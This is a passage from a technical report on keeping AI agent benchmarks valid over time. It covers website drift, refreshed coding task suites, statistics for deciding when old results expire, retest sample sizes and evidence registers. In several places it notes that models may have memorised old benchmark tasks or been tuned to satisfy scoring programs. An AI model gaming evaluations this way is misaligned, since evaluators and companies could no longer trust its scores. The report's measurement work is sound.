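A checking model can also wrongly report success, which keeps an impossible task in the suite. So a person should attempt a random sample of both the tasks the model accepted and those it rejected. Maintainers could also use models from two developers and keep a task if either model completes it. This would keep more of the hard tasks but create more chances for a false success.

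### Repairs by people

In WebCanvas, Pan and colleagues use software to find broken tasks and people to fix them. The software replays the recorded steps at regular intervals and reports any that fail. In the three months of upkeep mentioned earlier, the maintainers deleted seven expired tasks and recorded new paths for 11 others.

The suite had 542 tasks, so 3.3% broke in a quarter of a year. The annual rate is

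$$r = \frac{-\ln(524/542)}{0.25} \approx 0.14,$$

well below the 0.35 estimated earlier for Mind2Web's recorded tasks, even though both figures count changed paths. Pan and colleagues had already screened the tasks, so the remaining ones were unusually sturdy. A suite with many hotel and flight bookings should expect more repairs.

Each repair took about half as much human effort as the original annotation of a task. If the pace observed over three months continued for a year, maintainers would make 72 repairs, which would take as much work as annotating 36 tasks, or about 7% of the original effort. The suite would also lose 28 tasks a year unless the maintainers replaced them.

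*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang et al., 2025) reduces the need for repairs by storing conditions instead of answers. The benchmark has 130 research tasks, such as choosing furniture within a budget, and the right answers to 57 of them explicitly change over time. An AI judge breaks each task into many small checks and compares the agent's answer with the web pages it cites. If a wardrobe's price rises, the right choice may change, but the judge can still check that the chosen wardrobe fits the budget and that the cited page shows its price. Many tasks also let the agent choose which websites to use, so losing one site need not break them.

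This method doesn't cover answers that change constantly, such as exchange rates, which Gou and colleagues excluded. They had a person review 720 of the judge's individual checks and concluded that the judge was wrong in seven, or about 1%. They re-examined only the cases where the person and the judge disagreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that both made. An average task has 34 basic checks, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers would have at least one wrong check ($1 - 0.99^{34}$). Many of these errors wouldn't change whether the agent passed the task.

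Such tasks take many hours to build, which is a good reason to maintain them. Mind2Web 2 took at least 1,000 hours, or about eight hours per task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of its 110 tasks took an estimated 9 to 18 hours to build. If a tenth of these tasks needed replacing each year, the replacements would take about 100 to 200 hours.

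To reduce this work, Gill and colleagues chose information that seldom changes and is available on several sites. They also listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose reference data come from websites, and they promise to check these by hand at regular but unspecified intervals. Automatic checks will run alongside the manual ones and replace them only if they prove consistently accurate. This is slower than PersonaTrail's procedure, but it tests the automatic checker before anyone relies on it.

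Gill and colleagues will replace a badly affected task with one of similar scope and difficulty, record the change as a new version and archive the old version. The archive will help readers see what an earlier agent had to do, but it doesn't preserve the live websites, so nobody can use it to repeat the old test exactly.

### New coding tasks on a schedule

The most automated refreshing is in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects. A later selection of 500 tasks that people had checked, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard test. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, built a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects and a plan to add more every month. Their pipeline has three stages:

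1. A program searches popular projects for reported problems that developers have since fixed, where the fix came with new or changed tests.
2. An AI agent called RepoLaunch reads the project's instructions, installs the software it needs and saves a working container image.
3. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the developers' fix. It keeps the task if at least one test changes from failing to passing and the results are the same every time.

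To stop newer packages from breaking old projects, RepoLaunch uses a "time machine", a server that offers only the package versions that existed when the developers were working on the problem.

Automation saves a lot of human work, but it can use a lot of computing resources and doesn't work for every project. Zhang and colleagues note that setting up the environments for an earlier benchmark, SWE-Gym, took more than 200 hours of manual work, and that another benchmark took 68 experts about a year. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) tried using an interactive agent for the installation step. The agent sometimes worked better but used far more computing resources than the method they chose, in which a model writes up to three installation recipes and corrects them after errors. This method produced a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of projects,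 so the tasks probably come disproportionately from projects that are easy to install.

### What the newer tasks revealed

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same settings on two benchmarks. It solved 43.2% of the older tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the newer ones in SWE-bench-Live.

Memorised answers could explain some of this gap, but another result in the paper is a reason for caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was tested on SWE-bench-Live problems reported from January 2024 to April 2025, and its success rate showed no clear trend with the date of the problem. If memorisation had a large effect within this suite, the model should have done better on the older problems, which it was more likely to have seen in training.

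The agent did slightly better on projects that also appear in SWE-bench (23.0%) than on others (18.9%). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents overfit to the familiar projects. But the first group has only 216 tasks, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. Even on the familiar projects, the score was far below 43.2%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, since people checked the Verified tasks for clarity and fair tests, while an automatic pipeline lets more faulty tasks through.

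Badertdinov and colleagues compared several openly available models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. The table shows the share of tasks solved by four of them, averaged over five runs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
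| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on the old benchmark but did not beat it on the new tasks. Harder or faulty new tasks could lower every model's score, but they don't easily explain this difference. The March version may have memorised the old tasks or been tuned to their style. The published percentages also imply that there were only 105 new tasks, so the new test could have missed a real improvement of a few points.

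The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks any result that includes problems reported before the model's release. The mark warns readers that the model may have memorised those problems, but does not prove that it did.

### Refreshing for two different reasons

The coding suites run each task in a saved image, so drift affects them little. They need new tasks mainly because models may learn the old answers. A website benchmark has both problems, and solving one may not solve the other. If a maintainer updates a checker after Apple changes a web address, the question and answer stay the same, so a model that memorised the answer can still pass. A new question about a live website may not have a memorised answer, but it may break a month later.

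Drift and memorisation also call for different tests. To detect drift, a person can try the old tasks on the current site. To look for memorisation, a tester can compare a model's scores on similar tasks from before and after its training cutoff. This comparison works only if the two sets of tasks are equally difficult, which isn't clearly true of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live.

### How often should maintainers repair a suite?

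Suppose that all the tasks work just after a round of repairs and then break at a constant rate $r$, as in the half-life model. After a time $t$, the broken share is $1 - e^{-rt}$. If the maintainers repair the suite every $T$ years, the average broken share between repairs is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-rt}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

The table uses the two Mind2Web rates given earlier, 0.35 a year for tasks with their recorded paths and 0.13 a year for undated tasks that only have to remain possible.

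| Time between repairs | Average broken, $r = 0.35$ | Broken just before repair, $r = 0.35$ | Average broken, $r = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16% | 30% | 6% |
| Six months | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| Three months | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| One month | 1.4% | 3% | 0.5% |

At the higher breakage rate, an agent that completes 90% of working tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 76% on average with yearly repairs and 86% with quarterly repairs. When $rT$ is small, the average broken share is close to $rT/2$, so halving the repair interval roughly halves that share.

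More frequent rounds add few repairs. At the higher rate, a suite of 100 tasks needs about 30 repairs a year with yearly rounds and 34 with quarterly ones. Quarterly rounds require four times as much checking, but most of it can be automatic if the maintainers have recordings to replay.

Like the half-life model, the formula assumes that all tasks are equally fragile. It also assumes that repaired tasks are as likely to break as before and that each round finds and fixes every broken task. If each quarterly round caught only four in five broken tasks, the average broken share would settle at about 6% instead of 4%. Because tasks often break in batches, a single quarter could be much worse than the average.

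The averages apply to tests run at random times between repairs. A tester who can choose the date should check the tasks just before the test, as PersonaTrail's maintainers do. The broken share is then close to zero, however long ago the previous check was.

### Running a fixed set and a refreshed set together

New tasks keep a benchmark current but make it harder to compare scores over time. GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks and 26.7% of those from March and April. Judging by the percentages, the two sets had 117 and 105 tasks, so the standard error of the difference could be as high as six points. The model was the same for both sets, so the lower score may be due to harder tasks or to chance.

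One compromise is to replace only part of the suite at a time. SWE-bench-Live has a smaller set of 300 tasks, with 50 from each of six months. If the maintainers added a new month and dropped the oldest, 250 tasks would remain for comparing agents across the update. But after six updates, none of the original tasks would remain.

Comparisons over longer periods are better made with a second set of tasks that stays fixed, runs in a frozen environment and is at least partly private. Gou and colleagues, for example, publish the instructions for all 130 of their tasks but hide the scoring programs for 120. This makes it harder for developers to train an agent to satisfy the scoring programs, but outsiders can't check the hidden ones for faults.

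Scores on the fixed and refreshed sets are more informative together than either is alone. If a new agent beats the old one on both sets, it has probably improved. If it does better only on the fixed set, the developer may have tuned it to those tasks or the answers may have leaked. If its refreshed score falls while its fixed score stays the same, the new tasks may be harder or the live sites may have changed in ways the agent can't handle. A bridge run, with the older agent on the same new tasks, helps check whether the tasks are harder, because harder tasks should lower its score too. Testers should report the two scores separately, since an average would hide these differences.

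Running both a fixed set of tasks and a set of new ones costs more, or makes each score less precise. If a tester can afford 200 tasks and the agent succeeds on about 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for one set of 200 and 4.6 points for each of two sets of 100. A company that only wants to know whether an agent can do today's work could spend most of its budget on new tasks and run the fixed set only when it switches agents.

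## How can the remaining value of an old result be calculated?

A company deciding whether to keep using an agent often has only a test result that is months old. It can't calculate what that result is still worth by applying a standard discount for age. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that the useful question is which part of the conclusion depends on the tested system being close to the current one.

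To calculate an old result's remaining value, the company needs a precise claim, such as "this agent completes at least 85% of these tasks on the sites our customers use". A test could show that this claim is false because it specifies the agent (with its model, harness and settings), the tasks, the sites and a minimum success rate. A claim like "the agent is good at booking travel" is too vague for any test to disprove.

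*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. This works for agents too if each draw is a case, meaning a task plus its environment on a given day. One case might be a hotel search on Booking.com as the site stood on 5 March. The old test drew its cases from a distribution $P$. Customers now meet cases from a different distribution, $Q$, because the sites have changed and perhaps because people ask for different things.

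### The worst case

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is also the smallest share of the old cases that one would have to replace to turn the old mix into the new one. Call this share $d$. If the agent succeeds on a share $a$ of the cases that go out and a share $b$ of those that come in, then

$$\text{old rate} - \text{new rate} = d\,(a - b).$$

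Since $a$ and $b$ are both between 0 and 1, the two rates differ by at most $d$. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper about classifiers, includes a lemma with the same bound for the average of any score between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent succeeded on 90% of the old cases and the distance is 0.10. In the worst case, it succeeded on every case that was removed and fails on every case that was added, so its success rate falls to 80%. The 85% claim is certain to hold only if the distance is 0.05 or less. These figures assume that the 90% is exact. If it came from 100 tasks, its standard error is three points, so a cautious tester would start from about 85% and could guarantee only 75%.

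### Why the bound is loose and the distance hard to measure

Real changes are rarely this harmful. If a tenth of the cases change and the agent's success rate on them falls from 90% to 60%, the overall rate falls by three points, not the worst-case ten. The distance also counts differences that don't matter to the agent. If a site adds a banner to every page, no new case is identical to an old one, so $d = 1$ and the agent's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The redesigns in *TimeWarp* and the tool updates in *MCPEvol-Bench* also changed nearly every case, but most agents' scores moved by far less than this range allows.

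Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, make the same complaint about a similar bound for classifiers. They add that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a limited sample unless they know something about the distributions. (Their version of the distance is twice the one used here.)

A simple classifier trained to tell old examples from new ones can help estimate how much they differ. If it sorts an equal mix correctly 80% of the time, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at least $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, apart from sampling error. But a classifier that fails to tell them apart doesn't show that the distance is small, because it may have missed a difference that would stop an agent.

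Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon product reviews, training on one type of product and testing on clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance was too large for the bound to be numerically meaningful. But larger distances went with more errors, so a rough measure of distance may at least show which old results to trust least.

A tester who saved screenshots can also compare each old task with the current site. If 10 of 100 tasks have changed, that suggests a distance of about 0.10 or less for that set of tasks. However, almost every page will have changed in some detail, so the tester has to decide which changes could affect the agent. Counting only those changes makes the estimate more useful, but the reliability of the bound then depends on the tester's judgment.

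### How far back to look

A company can run new tests and decide how many old results to average with them, instead of bounding the change. For example, it might test the same agent on 50 new tasks every month, when the agent's true success rate has been falling by one point a month and is now 80%.

| Months averaged | Estimate too high by | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
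| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the previous two columns. Here, using four months of results gives the smallest error, and using a full year is no better than using the latest month alone.

The company can't calculate this table in practice, because it doesn't know how fast the rate is falling. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, solve this problem for predictive models in general. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the average of the $n_k$ results from the last $k$ periods, $\mu_j$ the true rate in period $j$, and $\mu$ the true rate now. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

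$$|\hat\mu_k - \mu| \le \underbrace{\max_j |\mu_j - \mu|}_{\text{bias from old data}} + \underbrace{\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n_k}} + \frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{3n_k}}_{\text{noise from few data}},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average variance of a single result. A longer window raises the first term and usually lowers the others. If the rate drifts by up to $\Delta$ per period, the best window is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$. When drift is eight times as fast, the best window is therefore a quarter as long, and the error is about twice as large.

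Han and colleagues' method chooses a window without requiring the value of $\Delta$. It compares the average over each window with the averages over all the shorter windows inside it. If two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the method counts the excess as bias. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the error of the best window in hindsight.

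The adaptive method was tested by using it to choose between models on real data. The weekly share of machine-learning papers about deep learning changed slowly, and the best fixed window tested was 64 weeks. Apartment prices in Dubai changed abruptly, and the best fixed window tested was four months. The adaptive method didn't beat the best fixed window in either case, but it avoided the large errors of the worst ones.

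This method can be slow to react when each batch is small. Suppose an agent passes 46 of 50 tasks every month for eleven months, then only 35 (70%) in the twelfth. If its true pass rate were still 92%, a result this low would occur far less than once in a thousand months. Yet with the settings Han and colleagues used in their experiments, the method would average the last nine months and estimate a pass rate of about 90%. A company should use such a method to estimate the current rate and run a separate test to detect sudden falls.

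Later work has extended the approach, though not to agents. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no window. The method splits the history into patterns of different lengths, discards those small enough to be noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. It can follow a steady trend better than an average does. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the window and the prediction model together. On US stock returns from 1990 to 2016, this scored 14% higher on the paper's measure of accuracy than the best fixed window did. The gains were largest in recessions, which suggests that the choice of how much history to keep matters most when conditions are changing fast.

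A company can also reuse results task by task. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a method that reuses the usual verdict for tasks that an agent has almost always passed or almost always failed, and reruns the others. This saves money after a small update to the agent but is risky after a change to a website. If a company reuses passes for 70 of 100 tasks and a redesign makes the agent fail 10 of the 100, rerunning the other 30 will find only about three of those failures.

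### How many tasks does a retest need?

Suppose the old success rate was 90% and the company wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it treats the old rate as known, the number of independent tasks it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

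The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. The formula comes from *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. *Sample sizes required* uses the same change as an example, but with a 90% chance of detection, and gets a sample size of 102.

The formula approximates whole numbers of failures by a smooth curve, which makes 69 tasks slightly too few. If the company runs 69 tasks and raises the alarm at 12 failures, it has only a 75% chance of detecting the fall. The correction suggested on NIST's page adds one divided by the size of the change, which gives 79 tasks. With 79 tasks and an alarm at 13 failures, the chance of detection is 82% and the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%.

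The old success rate is itself an estimate, so more tasks are needed. If the old and new tests used separate sets of tasks of equal size, each set would need about 155 tasks. Reusing the same tasks lowers the number needed, because some tasks are hard both times and others are easy both times. If 12% of tasks went from success to failure and 2% went from failure to success, about 81 tasks would be enough.

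The cost depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 79 runs would cost about $400 to $1,200. Checking 50 scenarios separately, with 100 runs each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Related tasks

These numbers are for independent tasks. Ten tasks on one travel site are not independent, because a new calendar could make the agent fail them all. If each site has $m$ tasks and the correlation between results on the same site is $\rho$, the company has to multiply the number of tasks by

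$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With ten tasks per site and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the company would need about 193 tasks instead of 69. Alternatively, it could use 69 sites with one task each.

The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large. It would take about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

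Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of questions that often require tools. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the level of difficulty. At a correlation of 0.5, a tester who runs each task five times needs 207 runs, over about 42 tasks, to get as much information as from single runs of 69 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using more tasks with fewer repeats when the number of runs is fixed.

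### Repeated looks

If a company retests an unchanged agent every month on fresh tasks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the company can lower the chance of a false alarm in each retest to 5% divided by 12, or about 0.42%. Each retest then requires about 128 tasks instead of 69.

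Checking the results during a test causes a similar problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the interval looks convincing will be wrong too often. The paper uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester stops.

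A tester who only needs to decide whether an agent's success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80% can use an older method, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester starts with the number 1, doubles it after every failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after every success, because a failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90% and a success is 8/9 as likely. If the number reaches 16 or more, the tester concludes that the rate has fallen. If it drops below 0.21, the tester concludes that the rate hasn't fallen. The earliest this can happen is after 14 straight successes. On average, the test takes about 43 tasks if the rate has fallen to 80% and 37 if it is still 90%. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% with this method in three test scenarios. The saving is largest when the agent's success rate is clearly above or below both rates.

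For agents already in use, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that can run indefinitely. It warns only when the error rate exceeds the old one by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes rarely trigger it. When conditions keep changing, this test and the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) track the average error rate since monitoring began. That average can react slowly. If an agent fails 10% of tasks for 100 days and then 20%, with equal use every day, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%.

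### Task half-life and validity period

Mind2Web's recorded tasks have a half-life of about two years, but this measures how quickly the tasks break, not how long an agent's success lasts. An agent may still be able to do a task that broke only because its dates passed, and it may start failing a task that still works because the site has added a new calendar the agent can't operate.

The validity period of a result also depends on how far the result is above the claim. Suppose tasks change at Mind2Web's rate of 0.35 a year, and the agent copes with a share $c$ of the changes. A success rate of 90% then falls to 85% after

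$$t = \frac{\ln(0.90/0.85)}{0.35\,(1 - c)}$$

years. If the agent copes with none of the changes, this is two months. If it copes with 80% of them, it is ten months. Both are well short of the two-year half-life, because the claim leaves room for a fall of only five points. A claim of 60% would last much longer.

This calculation leaves out chance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) models an agent's success rate as moving up or down at random each week. If the latest estimate has variance $P_T$ and each week adds $q$, the variance after $h$ weeks is $P_T + qh$. Take an estimate of 90% with a standard error of two points, and suppose the rate typically moves by one point a week. To be 95% confident that the rate is still above 85%, the company needs

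$$1.645\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 \times h} \le 5,$$

which holds for about five weeks. If the rate typically moves by only 0.3 points a week, it holds for more than a year. The answer depends heavily on $q$, so a company that tests regularly should estimate it from its own results. *Reliability of AI Agents* does this in two ways, first from all the weeks and then without the jumps that coincided with new releases. The second figure is the movement that the company's release records don't account for.

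Both formulas describe gradual change, but *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that evidence often loses its value in sudden steps. A major redesign can end the validity period in a day, so the calculated period applies only while nobody knows of such a change.

### Rare, costly failures

A success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose an agent fails 10% of bookings, and each failure costs $1 in staff time. After the site adds a confirmation step, the agent fails 8% of bookings, including 0.5% in which it pays twice, at a cost of $500 each. The success rate rises from 90% to 92%, but the average cost of failures rises from $0.10 to about $2.58 per booking.

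The retest described above would probably miss double payments, because the chance of seeing even one in 69 independent bookings is 29%. The company would need about 600 bookings for a 95% chance. It could instead write tests aimed at the payment step, where such a failure is most likely, and make a separate claim about how often the agent pays twice.

The total variation bound also applies to costs if the distance is multiplied by the largest possible cost. If a failure can cost up to $500 and the distance is 0.10, the average cost could rise by as much as $50 per booking. An old result may therefore still be good enough for an agent that searches for hotels but far too weak for one that pays for them.

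## When should a deployed agent be tested again?

A company can calculate how long a test result should stay valid, but a website redesign may invalidate it the next day. The company therefore needs a rule for when to test again. It can retest on a fixed date, after a specified change, or when monitoring shows a drop in performance.

### What each rule misses

Suppose a company tests a booking agent on 1 March. The table gives a failure that each rule would miss.

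| Rule | Example | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Retest every six months | On 2 March the site adds a calendar that the agent can't use, and the company relies on the old result until September |
| Named change | Retest when the model, site or payment API changes | The payment provider changes how its API treats partial refunds and tells nobody |
| Fall in performance | Retest when completed bookings drop below 85% | The agent starts paying twice for one booking in 200, and each of these still counts as completed |

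A fixed date is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. However, it wastes money when nothing has changed.

When a company knows what changed, it can test the agent the same day and limit the test to the affected parts. A program can detect some changes automatically by comparing a tool's definition with a stored copy every morning, although this won't catch the silent failures described earlier.

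Monitoring uses real customers' requests, so it can reveal a change that nobody thought to list, but customers experience the failures that set off the alarm. The sequential test in the previous section needs about 43 tasks on average to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. About nine of those tasks would fail, roughly four more than at a 90% success rate.

These weaknesses are different enough that a company should use all three rules together.

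### R-BED's Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to combine fixed dates with named changes. R-BED is a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, and its Evidence Validity Register has one record for each piece of evidence behind that decision. The table shows a completed record for a hypothetical agent that handles refunds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
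| Claim | The agent completes at least 85% of valid refund requests |
| Test and traces | Links to the test and the saved runs (94 of 100 requests completed) |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and monitoring, including version 3 of the payment API |
| Tested conditions | Refunds up to $200, requested in English |
| Date of evidence | 1 September |
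| Owner | The head of testing |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 87% to 98% |
| Review-by date | 1 December |
| Hard expiry (optional) | 1 March |
| Triggers | A new model, or any change to the payment API |
| Required reassessment | Rerun the 100 requests |
| Dependencies | Payment API and model: critical. Refund policy documents: relevant. Permission to operate depends on this record |

Someone has to check by the review date whether the evidence still holds. After the hard expiry date, the evidence can't support the claim, and any permission to operate that depends on this record has to end by then.

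When a component changes, the response depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| Size of change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

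"No effect" means the company only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but can't justify new decisions, such as raising the refund limit. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved.

### The payment API adds a required parameter

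Srivastava's own example is an invented refund agent, but none of its four worked changes involves the payment API. Suppose that on 10 October the payment provider starts to require a `reason_code` with every refund. The API now rejects the old calls, and by the usual convention for software version numbers that makes the change major. The company has four pieces of evidence about its agent:

| Evidence | Dependence on the payment API | Response |
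|---|---|---|
| The agent completes valid refunds | Critical | Invalid |
| A server blocks refunds above the limit | Relevant | Retest |
| Staff get an alert and step in on time | Peripheral | Review |
| The agent shows account data only to the account's owner | None | No effect |

The first claim becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the agent must decide whether to let it continue. If the company had classed the change as minor, every response except the last would be one step milder, so a careless classification could leave the first claim standing until the retest.

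The old 100 requests may not be enough for the retest. The company should add requests from customers who gave no reason, to see whether the agent asks for one or invents one. It should also check that the agent pays only once if its first call is rejected and it tries again.

This works only if the record lists the payment API as a dependency. For the evidence that over-limit refunds are blocked, Srivastava names the model, the authorisation service and the prompt as dependencies. If that is the full list, the new parameter would count as having no effect. An incomplete list can therefore give less protection than an empty one, because a record with no dependencies listed would get a retest, since nobody could show that the change was irrelevant to it.

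Many small patches can also add up to a large change without triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves companies to set their own limit on these. Someone must notice and report each change, so the review date remains important for catching any that are missed.

Srivastava also suggests basing schedules on how much harm a failure could cause and how well the safeguards work. In the illustrative schedule for the riskiest cases, the company retests its safeguards every month and renews permission at least every 90 days. In the one for the least risky cases, it does both once a year.

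The register is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions or how much work it takes to maintain. Srivastava has published a script that reproduces the invented example, but the public R-BED software doesn't include the register.

### Decay rates, expiry conditions and old verdicts

*The AI Evaluability Gap* argues that the time between tests should depend on how fast the evidence actually decays, and that convention is a poor reason for choosing a year. Evidence about a stable classifier may last for years, while evidence about an agent in a changing market may need renewal within weeks. As an illustration, the paper lets confidence in a decision fall from its starting value $C_0$ at a constant rate $\lambda$. If the decision requires confidence of at least $\tau$, the next test is due after

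$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/\tau)}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose confidence starts at 95% and halves in a year. A decision that requires 90% confidence then needs a new test after about a month, and one that requires 80% needs it after about three months. The same evidence can therefore be too old to justify letting an agent issue refunds but recent enough to let it answer questions about them. The framework is conceptual and does not include a measured decay rate for any agent.

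Mirto and colleagues want companies to write down the expiry conditions before they deploy an agent. For each claim, the company would state which changes invalidate it, which warning signs are enough to act on, and how much to test again. Otherwise, they argue, monitoring can show that something changed but not whether the approval still stands.

Mirto and colleagues construct an example of a hospital agent that may give medication advice only if the laboratory results are less than 60 minutes old. The claim that the agent obeys this rule expires if the hospital changes the rule or the format of the tool that supplies the results. The test's age alone wouldn't reveal the problem, since a test from yesterday is out of date if the tool changed this morning. They describe their recommendations as their own interpretation of the literature and haven't tested them.

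*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) separates what a past run showed from what that run can support now. If a test in September found that an agent paid a refund exactly once, that remains true of that run. Before anyone uses the verdict in a current report, Gao's system checks that the record belongs to the right agent and task, that its files are intact, and that the definition of success and the checking software still match. If a check fails, the system withholds the current report but keeps the old verdict.

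Gao tested this part by altering the records of six runs in eight ways each, which made 48 altered records. A simpler check that only compared file fingerprints accepted 36 of them, because the files were intact even though they no longer matched, for example, the task specification or the checker. The full check rejected all 48 and accepted the originals. This shows that the system detects the mismatches it was designed to detect. However, the agents worked in simulated services, and the experiment didn't include a live API that changed by itself.

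### An interview agent that changed between releases

The best evidence on how a deployed agent changes comes from *Reliability of AI Agents*, the October 2026 study whose model of weekly movement appeared in the previous section. It covers a voice-and-video agent that the recruitment firm micro1 uses to interview job applicants. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 real interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their checklist had nine groups of items, such as interruptions, delays and the match between sound and picture.

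The scores depended heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer scored every batch, and a second, who joined in late May, gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. As a result, the raw average barely changed over the five months. After adjusting for the reviewer, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

This is a serious problem for a rule based on monitoring, because a stricter reviewer can set off a false alarm and a more lenient one can hide a real decline. Replacing an AI judge with a newer version could cause the same errors. The researchers could correct for the change only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. A company that changes its reviewers or its judge should therefore have the old and new ones score some of the same runs.

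A checklist can also miss a decline if it doesn't cover what went wrong. On a test version of the agent, one reviewer's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the checklist scores hardly changed.

The firm released three updates that changed the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. But the largest jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April release. When the researchers left out the changes around the three releases, their estimate of the agent's typical weekly movement rose from 0.075 to 0.086 standard deviations. Most of the remaining movement came from the late-May jump. When they also left out that jump, the scores were consistent with no movement.

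The study gives three possible causes for movement between releases:

- The firm changed a setting that its release records didn't cover.
- The company that supplies the AI model updated it under the same name.
- The mix of interviews changed. For example, software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

The data can't distinguish these, and the late-May jump might also be a delayed effect of the April release.

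If the firm had tested only after its own releases, it would have had no reason to test between mid-April and mid-July and would have missed the jump in May. That jump was an improvement, but the firm would also have missed a decline of the same size. Changes to other companies' websites can also affect an agent that works on them, and its developer's release records don't cover those changes. A company should therefore not rely on its own updates, or its supplier's, as the only trigger for a retest.

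The researchers also estimated how long the last test would stay useful if the firm stopped testing and released nothing new. After about five weeks, the firm would no longer be able to tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around the April release. The 95% interval for this estimate is wide, from one week to 21 weeks, because there were only 14 batches and a few sudden jumps. Adopting five weeks as a standard interval for other agents would be a mistake.

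### Choosing the interval for scheduled tests

*Reliability of AI Agents* also gives a formula for balancing the cost of testing against the cost of relying on old results. Suppose each test costs $c$, and the company tests every $h$ weeks. The agent's success rate moves at random, adding a variance of $q$ each week. The average variance since the last test is then $qh/2$. If each unit of variance costs the company $\kappa$ per week in bad decisions, the total weekly cost is

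$$\frac{c}{h} + \frac{\kappa q h}{2},$$

which is lowest when

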